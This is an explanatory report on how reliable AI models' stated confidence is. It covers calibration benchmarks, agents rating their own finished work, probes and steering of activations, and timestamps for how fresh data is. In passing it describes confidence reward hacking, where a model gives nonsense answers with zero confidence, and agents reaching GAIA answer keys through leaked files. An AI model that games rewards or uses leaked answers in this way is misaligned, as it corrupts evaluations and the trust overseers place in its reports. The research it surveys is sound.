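Some models barely use the lower half of the confidence scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a large set of maths questions, with each model answering every question ten times. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Their stated confidence clustered on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

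Wang and colleagues report averages for Qwen3-8B over eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones. The model got 59% right on the maths benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.34 and a Brier score of 0.33. It got 45% right on the general ones, with a calibration error of 0.47 and a Brier score of 0.45. Both Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

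The AUROC was 0.72 on the maths questions and 0.66 on the general questions, so differences between the model's high confidence figures carried some information about which answers were correct. A receiver with enough past results could learn that an answer this model marks 0.99 is more likely to be correct than one it marks 0.95, much as relabelling fixed agent C earlier. Without those results, the receiver would treat both figures as near-certainty.

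Training that rewarded accurate confidence cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error on maths to 0.14, but the model's confidence still did not fall enough on harder problems. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### The wording of the request and pushback from users

Recent large models can state their confidence much more accurately on short factual questions. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from the widely used TriviaQA set, and dropped one question with a disputed answer. The models got 91% and 92% of the rest right. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.05. The models made only nine and eight errors, so a couple of different outcomes would shift these results noticeably.

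The models' stated confidence was less stable than their answers. In a separate call, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true. DeepSeek's stated confidence now averaged 78%, well below its accuracy, and its calibration error rose to 0.13. Sonnet's calibration error also rose slightly, but its AUROC improved to 0.96. Meyer and colleagues then reworded the request in two ways, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. Stated confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8.

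If the ward's scheduling program acts only on confidence figures of 0.8 or more, a developer who rewrites one sentence of the confidence prompt could change what the program does for up to one answer in eleven, even though the answers stay the same.

Meyer and colleagues found that repeating a question was a poor substitute for asking the model how confident it was. They collected three more answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the first. This agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake.

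Longer texts are harder to judge. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and Sonnet checked the claims against Wikipedia. DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, but with a gap this small, a reader who saw only the confidence figures could easily miss them.

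The results above all concern a model's first answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small models trivia questions, replied with a user message that tried to talk the model out of its answer, and measured calibration after each turn. The table gives the calibration error of the models' stated confidence before and after that message on three question sets.

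| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

The error rose in eight of the nine cases. Zhang and colleagues also tracked Llama's answers, and far more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When they measured confidence from Llama's token probabilities, the model had just given up a correct answer in nearly a quarter of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

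Gemma was much steadier than the other two, so the size of the effect depends on the model, and these results may not apply to current large models. They still show why each record needs to cover a single reply. If the nurse objects that the shelf looked empty this morning and the agent changes its answer, the 0.90 from the first reply no longer applies, and a small model's next confidence figure may be less reliable than its first.

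### Agents that judge their own finished work

An agent has more information for judging whether it succeeded than a model answering a trivia question, because it can look back at what it did. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well agents use this information, with 15 models released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

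After each task, the agent received the full history of its work and a prompt to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt listed factors to consider, such as whether the agent had run into errors, whether the task was ambiguous and, for GAIA, whether the agent had checked the answer against several sources. It also labelled ranges of the scale, from "very uncertain, likely incorrect" (0 to 20) to "very confident, highly certain of correctness" (81 to 100).

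The prompt never mentions probability, but the testers divide the score by 100 and treat the result as a probability. An agent that chooses 85 because it falls in the top band would count as underconfident if it succeeded 97% of the time. ConfidenceBench avoids this problem by explaining what 25, 50 and 100 mean. In the Princeton tests, when an agent's reply contained no readable number, the software estimated one from the errors during the task, so a few of the figures may not be self-reports.

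Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* sums up the result as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates". The table shows three models' results on GAIA and τ-bench. The GAIA rows come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench rows come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Princeton reports calibration and Brier scores as one minus the error. The table converts them back to errors, so lower is better in both columns.

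| Model and test | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
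| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Calibration error falls steeply from the oldest model to the newest on both tests. Some of that fall would have happened even if the agents had become no better at predicting their own success, because higher success rates are closer to the confidence they claim. For example, an agent that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.77 when it succeeds 13% of the time and 0.27 when it succeeds 63% of the time.

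Discrimination has no such trend on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 separates its successes from its failures slightly less well than GPT-5.2. The three most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA were better calibrated than the three least accurate, but worse at discrimination. Their calibration error averaged 0.22, compared with 0.48, and their AUROC averaged 0.64, compared with 0.74. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 79.2%, had the lowest AUROC, 0.57. Its calibration error of 0.21 and Brier score of 0.20 are about what it would have got by claiming complete certainty every time.

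A likely reason is that a capable agent corrects the mistakes it notices, so the failures that remain are mainly ones it didn't notice. Rabanser and colleagues offer a different explanation based on the tasks, and both could be true. On τ-bench, a simulated customer reacts to what the agent does, which may help the agent tell whether it is doing well, while the web pages it reads on GAIA give no such feedback.

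The researchers also let each agent skip the tasks on which it had stated the least confidence, to see whether its success rate on the others improved. On GAIA, it improved modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if they had skipped tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained a little. This seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 on the same benchmark, but with only 26 tasks, the discrepancy could be due to chance.

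If an agent solves a task with high confidence but the answer key is wrong, the result looks like overconfidence. When the Princeton team dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration was the measure that improved most. Meyer and colleagues found similar problems in trivia questions. Automatic scoring rejected "Hazell" because the key said "James Hazell", and one reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. Leaked answers can also make an agent seem better calibrated than it is, because an agent that has found the answer key has good reason to be confident. The Princeton team discovered that agents could reach GAIA's answers through an input file or copies on the web, and closed those routes for the final version.

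Princeton asked models for their confidence only after the task. Asking earlier does not seem to help, at least on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* found that agents were far too confident at the halfway point. Accurate confidence may be even harder to get in software engineering, since GPT-5.2-Codex could barely tell working patches from faulty ones in tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

### Where a stated figure is informative

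One way to compare these studies is to measure how much lower a model's Brier score is than if it had always stated its overall success rate as its confidence. On the trivia questions, the score was 49% lower for DeepSeek Flash and 34% lower for Claude Sonnet 5. On ConfidenceBench, it was 44% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For GPT-5.5 working as an agent, it was about 14% lower on GAIA and 4% lower on τ-bench.

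Stated confidence is useful when a strong recent model answers a short question that has a definite answer. It is most useful for choosing which answers to check first. When an agent reports on a finished task, its past success rate on similar tasks is nearly as good a guide to whether it succeeded as its stated confidence, and for some agents a better one. A small model's stated confidence needs correcting against its past results before use, unless its developers have trained it to state confidence accurately and tested it on questions of varying difficulty.

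If the pharmacy agent runs on a small model such as Qwen3-8B, it may state a confidence of about 0.90 for almost any reply. If it runs on a strong recent model, a reply rated 0.90 is probably more likely to be correct than one rated 0.60. Even then, the nurse can read 0.90 as a 90% chance that the reply is correct only if the pharmacy has compared that model's earlier confidence figures, obtained with the same prompt, with actual stock.

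## Where the stated figure comes from inside a model

The pharmacy can compare a model's confidence figures with its shelves without knowing where the figures come from. Their origin still matters, because it affects how far past results will carry over to new questions and whether a better figure is available. A sceptic could argue that a stated figure can't be worth much:

1. The figure is generated text.
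2. Models learn to generate text from human usage.
3. Text learned this way reflects how people talk about confidence, whatever the condition of the model that produces it.
4. Therefore the figure carries no privileged information about the model.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is mostly true, although developers also train models with rewards and on text from other models. The third is doubtful. A weather forecaster learned the phrase "70 per cent chance of rain" from other people but still looks at the pressure chart before choosing the number. Similarly, a model could learn its vocabulary from human usage while something inside it determines the figure.

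"Privileged" is also ambiguous. In the weak sense, the figure depends on an internal state related to being right. In the strong sense, nobody could get the same information without access to that model. A figure must be privileged in at least the weak sense to be useful, and the weak sense is enough. But if the figure is privileged only in that sense, another program could fill in the field just as well.

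### Signs of imitation

Early evidence supported the sceptic. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Training text shows a similar pattern, so the paper suggested that the models might be imitating the way people express confidence.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data for the source of a model's stated confidence. They worked mainly with OLMo models, whose developers publish that data. For each answered question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated figure. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the figure by comparing gradients, which describe how training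 on each text would adjust the model.

A ratio above 1 means that documents about the subject won more of these comparisons. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B but 0.78 for the larger OLMo2-13B, which was influenced more by generic text about confidence. Some of the documents that influenced the 13B model were unrelated to the question and merely contained words such as "confidence".

Imitation therefore seems to occur in some models, and making a model larger doesn't remove it. But gradient comparisons only estimate a document's influence, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without that document. A document could also teach a model how to write a probability without affecting whether it writes 0.6 or 0.9.

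### How probes and steering work

To find out what selects the number, researchers examine the model's activations. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers (5,120 of them in OLMo 3 32B). A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these lists:

1. Run the model on many questions with known answers, and save the list h from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the question.
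2. Label each list with 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, or with its success rate over repeated attempts.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b for which w·h + b best predicts the labels. The product w·h multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the results.
4. Test the formula on new questions.

Fitting a probe doesn't change the model. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its reading measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

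A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model may be unable to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe could already identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model's accuracy had risen to 89.6%, and the probe's was 99.1%.

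Activation steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes:

1. Collect activations from cases where the model states high confidence and cases where it states low confidence.
2. Subtract the average of the low cases from the average of the high ones. The difference is the steering vector v.
3. While the model generates text, replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
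4. Compare the output at different values of α.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used eleven prompt wordings to get both high and low confidence figures for the same questions, so the vector doesn't simply reflect which questions are hard. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% at a steering strength of α = 0.75 and 18% at α = −0.75. The vector therefore controls the stated figure, at least in part.

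### A value stored beside the answer

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or it could form a value while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google.

The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions for rating confidence, ending in a colon. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions after it. If those activations already control the stated figure, the model must have formed the value before it read the instructions.

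The researchers intervened in several ways:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did almost nothing.
- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the figure, though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence cases had a much smaller effect.
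- Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed the figure in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed it in about 21%.

The last result appeared only with a short prompt. With the longer one, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the value also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. Most of the other effects were partial, so Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the main route in the settings they studied, but not necessarily the only one. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

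The stated figure depends on a state that existed before anyone mentioned confidence, which is strong evidence against the sceptic's third premise. That state contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

The paper calls the stored value a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information in the stored value may have little to do with whether the answer is right, which would fit Kumaran's separate finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to an answer.

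### Accuracy and confidence at right angles

Miao and Ungar looked for an internal signal that tracks accuracy in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they fitted one probe to its success rate over 50 attempts at a question and another to its stated confidence. Both probes worked, and in Qwen the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

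They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving an activation along the accuracy direction would leave the confidence reading almost unchanged.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the result is what we would expect if the two signals were unrelated. It doesn't prove that they are, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together, depending on how the activations vary. A second method in the same paper, which compares averages instead of fitting probes, found some alignment, with a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence.

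When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their evidence doesn't fully support the name. Their prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment shows that adding a second task changed the activations, but not that working through a problem makes the later figure worse.

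They also tried to correct the stated figure. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success, and the software looked up the steering strength that normally produced that figure. The software then applied that steering while the model stated its confidence.

| Model, maths problems | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
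| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These errors are measured against the success rate over 50 attempts, so the target is capability confidence, not the correctness of one answer. The steered figure is at best a copy of the probe's reading, so a developer who has the probe can write that reading straight into the record. The developer needs steering only if the figure has to appear in the model's own text.

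The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Miao and Ungar are compatible, because a model can form a confidence value while answering and retrieve it faithfully even if that value is a poor guide to accuracy. The stated figure therefore carries privileged information in the weak sense, but in small untrained models it may carry very little that helps a receiver.

### Whether an outsider could know as much

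The strong sense requires a comparison with an outsider. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read the activations of a different model given the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted correctness about as well.

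One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions where only one of the two models succeeded. On these, a model's own activations had no advantage in maths but an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, perhaps because they reflected whether that model had stored the fact.

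These probes read only the question, so they might miss information that appears only in the finished answer. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also gave its predictors the answer, and found no consistent advantage for models that judged themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the same for behaviour in general. Given a model's measured history, another model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

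*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to the abstractions each model has learned. On that view, a model can predict itself successfully without observing its own processing.

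Other researchers test for such observation directly by adding a vector for a concept to the activations and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the added vectors, with almost no false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not have inferred the change from strange text it had already written. That paper's findings support introspection in a functional sense.

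Later experiments narrowed the claim. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four open models often also reported an injection when only the prompt pushed them towards a concept, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever the cause.

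A general alarm like this could be useful in a confidence field, because it matters more to the nurse that an answer is doubtful than why. But a model's answer can be correct even when something unusual happens inside it, as may occur with a question about an obscure drug. The model may also repeat a common misconception without anything unusual happening.

Singh and colleagues also require that an introspecting model represent its own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever an activation grew too large, without any self-monitoring. That rule would be good enough for a self-state record if it reported tampering at the right times. The pharmacy can therefore test whether the figure predicts errors without settling this part of the dispute.

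### Training a model to state better figures

If a model contains useful information that its stated figure doesn't reflect, training might connect the two. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose stated confidence was near maximum on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and counted the correct ones. The training target was a confidence of 95% if all ten were right, 5% if none were, and a value in between otherwise. Cacioli publicly registered the plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop. The plan was to keep only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on false answers.

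That filter removed 893 questions, including most of those with low targets. This left hardly any examples of low confidence, and the model became even more uniformly confident. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Because the result was negative, the rule required Cacioli to stop.

In an unregistered exploratory run, Cacioli put the missing questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model now gave almost only two figures, 95% and 5%. Answers it marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22%. A receiver with past results could replace each figure with its observed accuracy, but the training had again lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 points.

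The paper calls the ten-answer count "self-consistency" and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for it. But this count is of correct answers, so it requires an answer key, which a system in use doesn't have. Such a system can count only how many answers agree, which Meyer and colleagues found to be a much weaker guide.

Reinforcement learning offers another approach. Here the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier term:

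reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0) and c the stated confidence, as before. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The first term is essential because the Brier term alone would give an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could answer nonsense, state 0% confidence and receive the maximum reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can occur in practice when a reward combines accuracy and calibration badly.

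A scoring rule can be proper and still have this problem. If the logarithmic rule replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while one that is certainly wrong earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that combining a correctness reward with a scoring rule works if the rule's penalties are bounded and the correctness reward is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on new questions from that set and on six other sets.

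| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the model's confidence figures informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's ranking of answers carried over to the other question sets, but its calibration carried over only partly, since a calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

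Later work varies the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the model's probabilities for each possible confidence token, without reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains the model to give a confidence for its reasoning as well as its answer. It may be hard to improve both accuracy and calibration in one training process, because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the adjustments that raise an overconfident model's accuracy conflict with those that reduce its calibration error.

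### What the training teaches

A model trained to state its confidence may do so accurately because it has learned to detect its own errors, or because it has learned which subjects it is good at. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them.

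They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They also measured output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

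The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterward on topics held out from the training data. Some of this gain may come from a change of method, because the later estimates came from a probe attached to the trained model rather than from text.

Whether the estimates tracked accuracy or consistency depended on how close the questions were to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical subjects and tested on others, such as ophthalmology, its estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, even though the model reliably chose a wrong option on many questions. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were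 tested on science or medicine, their estimates tracked consistency again.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an observer would know from watching the model's past results. Consistency can be measured for any question, but firmly held false beliefs produce answers as consistent as firmly held true ones. This may be why repeated sampling failed on some of the trivia errors that Meyer and colleagues studied, where every new answer repeated the mistake.

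If a general-purpose model always gives the same wrong maximum dose for a drug, training it on other subjects probably won't lower its confidence in that dose, but training it on the pharmacy's own questions and outcomes might. The evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning, so a large reasoning model could behave differently.

### Asking the model or reading its activations

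Two of these studies compared a stated figure with a probe on the same questions. The table gives AUROC for each.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (Cacioli) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary reward, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

When asked for their confidence, both models gave almost useless figures. The probe was much better in Gemma but only slightly better in Qwen, where token probabilities did best. The Qwen probe read only the final layer, which may have been a poor choice. In Gemma, a probe on a middle layer reached 0.84. Training raised the score for stated confidence to 0.77 in Gemma and 0.69 in Qwen, which narrowed or reversed the gap. Reading activations therefore seems most useful when a model hasn't been trained to state its confidence.

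*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the activations an agent produces at every step of a task to estimate whether the attempt succeeded. It tests three open coding models on three kinds of task: running commands in a Linux shell, querying databases and writing Python functions. The averages below, calculated from the paper's results, cover all nine combinations of model and task.

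| Method | What it reads | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated token probabilities | One summary of the whole attempt | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Visible signals from step to step | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | How far activations move between steps | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Action Representation Probe | Activations at the end of each action | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

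The paper's main claim is that internal signals work better than visible ones, and the best method in every combination used activations. On average, though, measuring how activations moved did no better than following the visible signals. Only the probe on the actions had a clear advantage. Its Brier score was 4% to 31% lower, depending on the setting, than the score from always stating the agent's success rate.

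On shell tasks, DeepSeek-Coder's recalibrated token probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48, much like agent A in the earlier example.

Mammen and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so their experiment doesn't show whether probing an agent works better than asking it how confident it is. They also fitted and tested each probe on the same kind of task. A probe that works for database queries may not work for shell commands.

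### What access to the weights adds

An outside user of a model sees its text and, with some services, its token probabilities. The user can ask for a figure, repeat the question, have a second model judge the answer, or correct the figures using past results. A developer with access to the weights, the numbers that training has set inside the model, can also retrain it, steer it or fit a probe. If the hospital's supplier had that access, the pharmacy record could contain this field:

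```json
"confidence": {"value": 0.74, "target": "this_answer", "written_by": "activation_probe"}
```

The probe is a separate component that reads the model, so its figure is an outside observation, not a self-report. Once fitted, it adds little computation. It works without a confidence request, so its figure doesn't depend on how such a request is worded.

The developer would have to fit the probe to this model's answers about stock, using at least a few hundred cases with known outcomes. The probe would work only for this model, because the probe's weights don't correspond to anything in another model's activations. If model-b replaces model-a, the software should leave the field empty until the developer fits a new probe. The nurse can't repeat the probe's measurement, and so has to trust the supplier as well as the method.

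Even an excellent probe reads only the model, so it can't show that a ward has emptied the shelf since the last count.

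## How old the information behind an answer is

Data freshness covers how old the information behind an answer is and whether it is still true. A single "last updated" field is not enough to describe it, because even a simple answer involves several dates.

### Six dates behind one answer

Suppose a technician counts the amoxicillin capsules at 09:00 the next morning and enters the count in the database at 09:10. The agent fetches it at 09:40 for one nurse and uses the stored copy at 10:05 to answer another. The pharmacy treats a count as valid for 30 minutes.

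| Date | In this example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff, after which the model's training data contains little or nothing | Some time in 2025 | The developer |
| When the fact was true | 09:00 | The technician |
| When a source recorded it | 09:10 | The stock database |
| When the system fetched it | 09:40 | The agent host |
| When the system answered | 10:05 | The agent host |
| When the host issued the record | 10:05, or later if it sends a new record for the same answer | The agent host |

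An official statistic can have several dates attached to it. The US inflation figure for June 2023 describes June, but the government published it after the month ended, and it can revise some figures later. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to keep these dates separate to test what models know about the economy, and they scored every answer against the first published value.

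### Age and validity

The age of a piece of information is the current time minus the time it was recorded. At 10:05, a count made at 9:00 and fetched at 9:40 is 65 minutes old, but the fetch is only 25 minutes old. A record that gives only the fetch time therefore makes the count look 40 minutes newer than it is.

Validity is whether the fact still holds, which you can't work out from its age. A stock count taken at 09:00 is already wrong at 09:05 if a ward has just taken the last box, but it is still right at noon if nobody has touched the shelf.

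HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, has a practical rule for deciding when to stop relying on a copy. A cache keeps copies of pages so that it doesn't have to fetch them every time. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* gives this test for a stored copy:

response_is_fresh = (freshness_lifetime > current_age)

A copy's age is the time since the origin server, the page's source, generated or last confirmed it. Its freshness lifetime is the time from when the server generated it to when it expires. The pharmacy's count has a lifetime of 30 minutes and an age of 65 minutes, so it is stale. It expired at 09:30, ten minutes before the agent fetched it. Someone who measured its age from the fetch time would get 25 minutes and treat the count as fresh.

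An ordinary web cache would make the same mistake. The database is the origin server here and generates its response at 09:40, so the cache would calculate an age of 25 minutes. The database can prevent the error by sending an expiry time of 09:30 with the count, since HTTP allows expiry times in the past, which mark the copy as stale from the start.

HTTP also adds up a copy's age across caches, so the copy doesn't look newer each time it is passed on. If one cache holds a page for ten minutes and passes it to a second, which holds it for fifteen, the page's age is 25 minutes plus the time in transit. Agents that pass facts to each other need the same rule.

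Servers generally choose a lifetime during which they expect the content not to change significantly. If a server gives none, the cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the content last changed. If the capsule count had last changed five hours earlier, the estimate would be 30 minutes. A pharmacist could make a better estimate from dispensing records.

When a cached copy expires, the cache can check with the server whether the copy is still current. If the server returns "not modified", the copy's age resets to zero although its content is the same. In the pharmacy, that response would confirm only that the database entry hadn't changed, and someone would have to recount the shelf to confirm the actual stock.

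### Timestamps and quality codes in industry

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial equipment, such as sensors and the computers that control a plant. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, each reading can carry two timestamps and a status code:

- The source timestamp should show when the value or its status last changed. Only the originator of the data may set it, and every server that passes the reading on must leave it alone.
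- The server timestamp shows when a server received the value or last knew it to be accurate. Each server sets its own.
- The status code is Good, Uncertain or Bad, and a receiving program must check it before using the value.

The standard gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second but reports only changes. If its last report was three minutes ago, the source timestamp is three minutes old. The server still renews its own timestamp every half second, because if the connection is working and no report arrives, the value has not changed. A receiver can therefore see both that the value dates from three minutes ago and that it is still current.

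The pharmacy can't do this with a hand count, because the stock can change without any report. It could if an electronic cabinet reported every box that staff removed.

The status code has a weakness. A server that doesn't support status information must report Good, and in the JSON version, set out in the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue*, the server leaves the code out altogether when it is Good. A receiver may therefore be unable to tell a value that a server has checked from one that nobody has. A self-state record would do better to include the status every time and to allow "unknown", as the aircraft codes do:

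```json
"stock": {
  "value": 40,
  "status": "uncertain",
  "counted_at": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "fetched_at": "2026-12-05T09:40:00Z",
  "good_until": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z"
}
```

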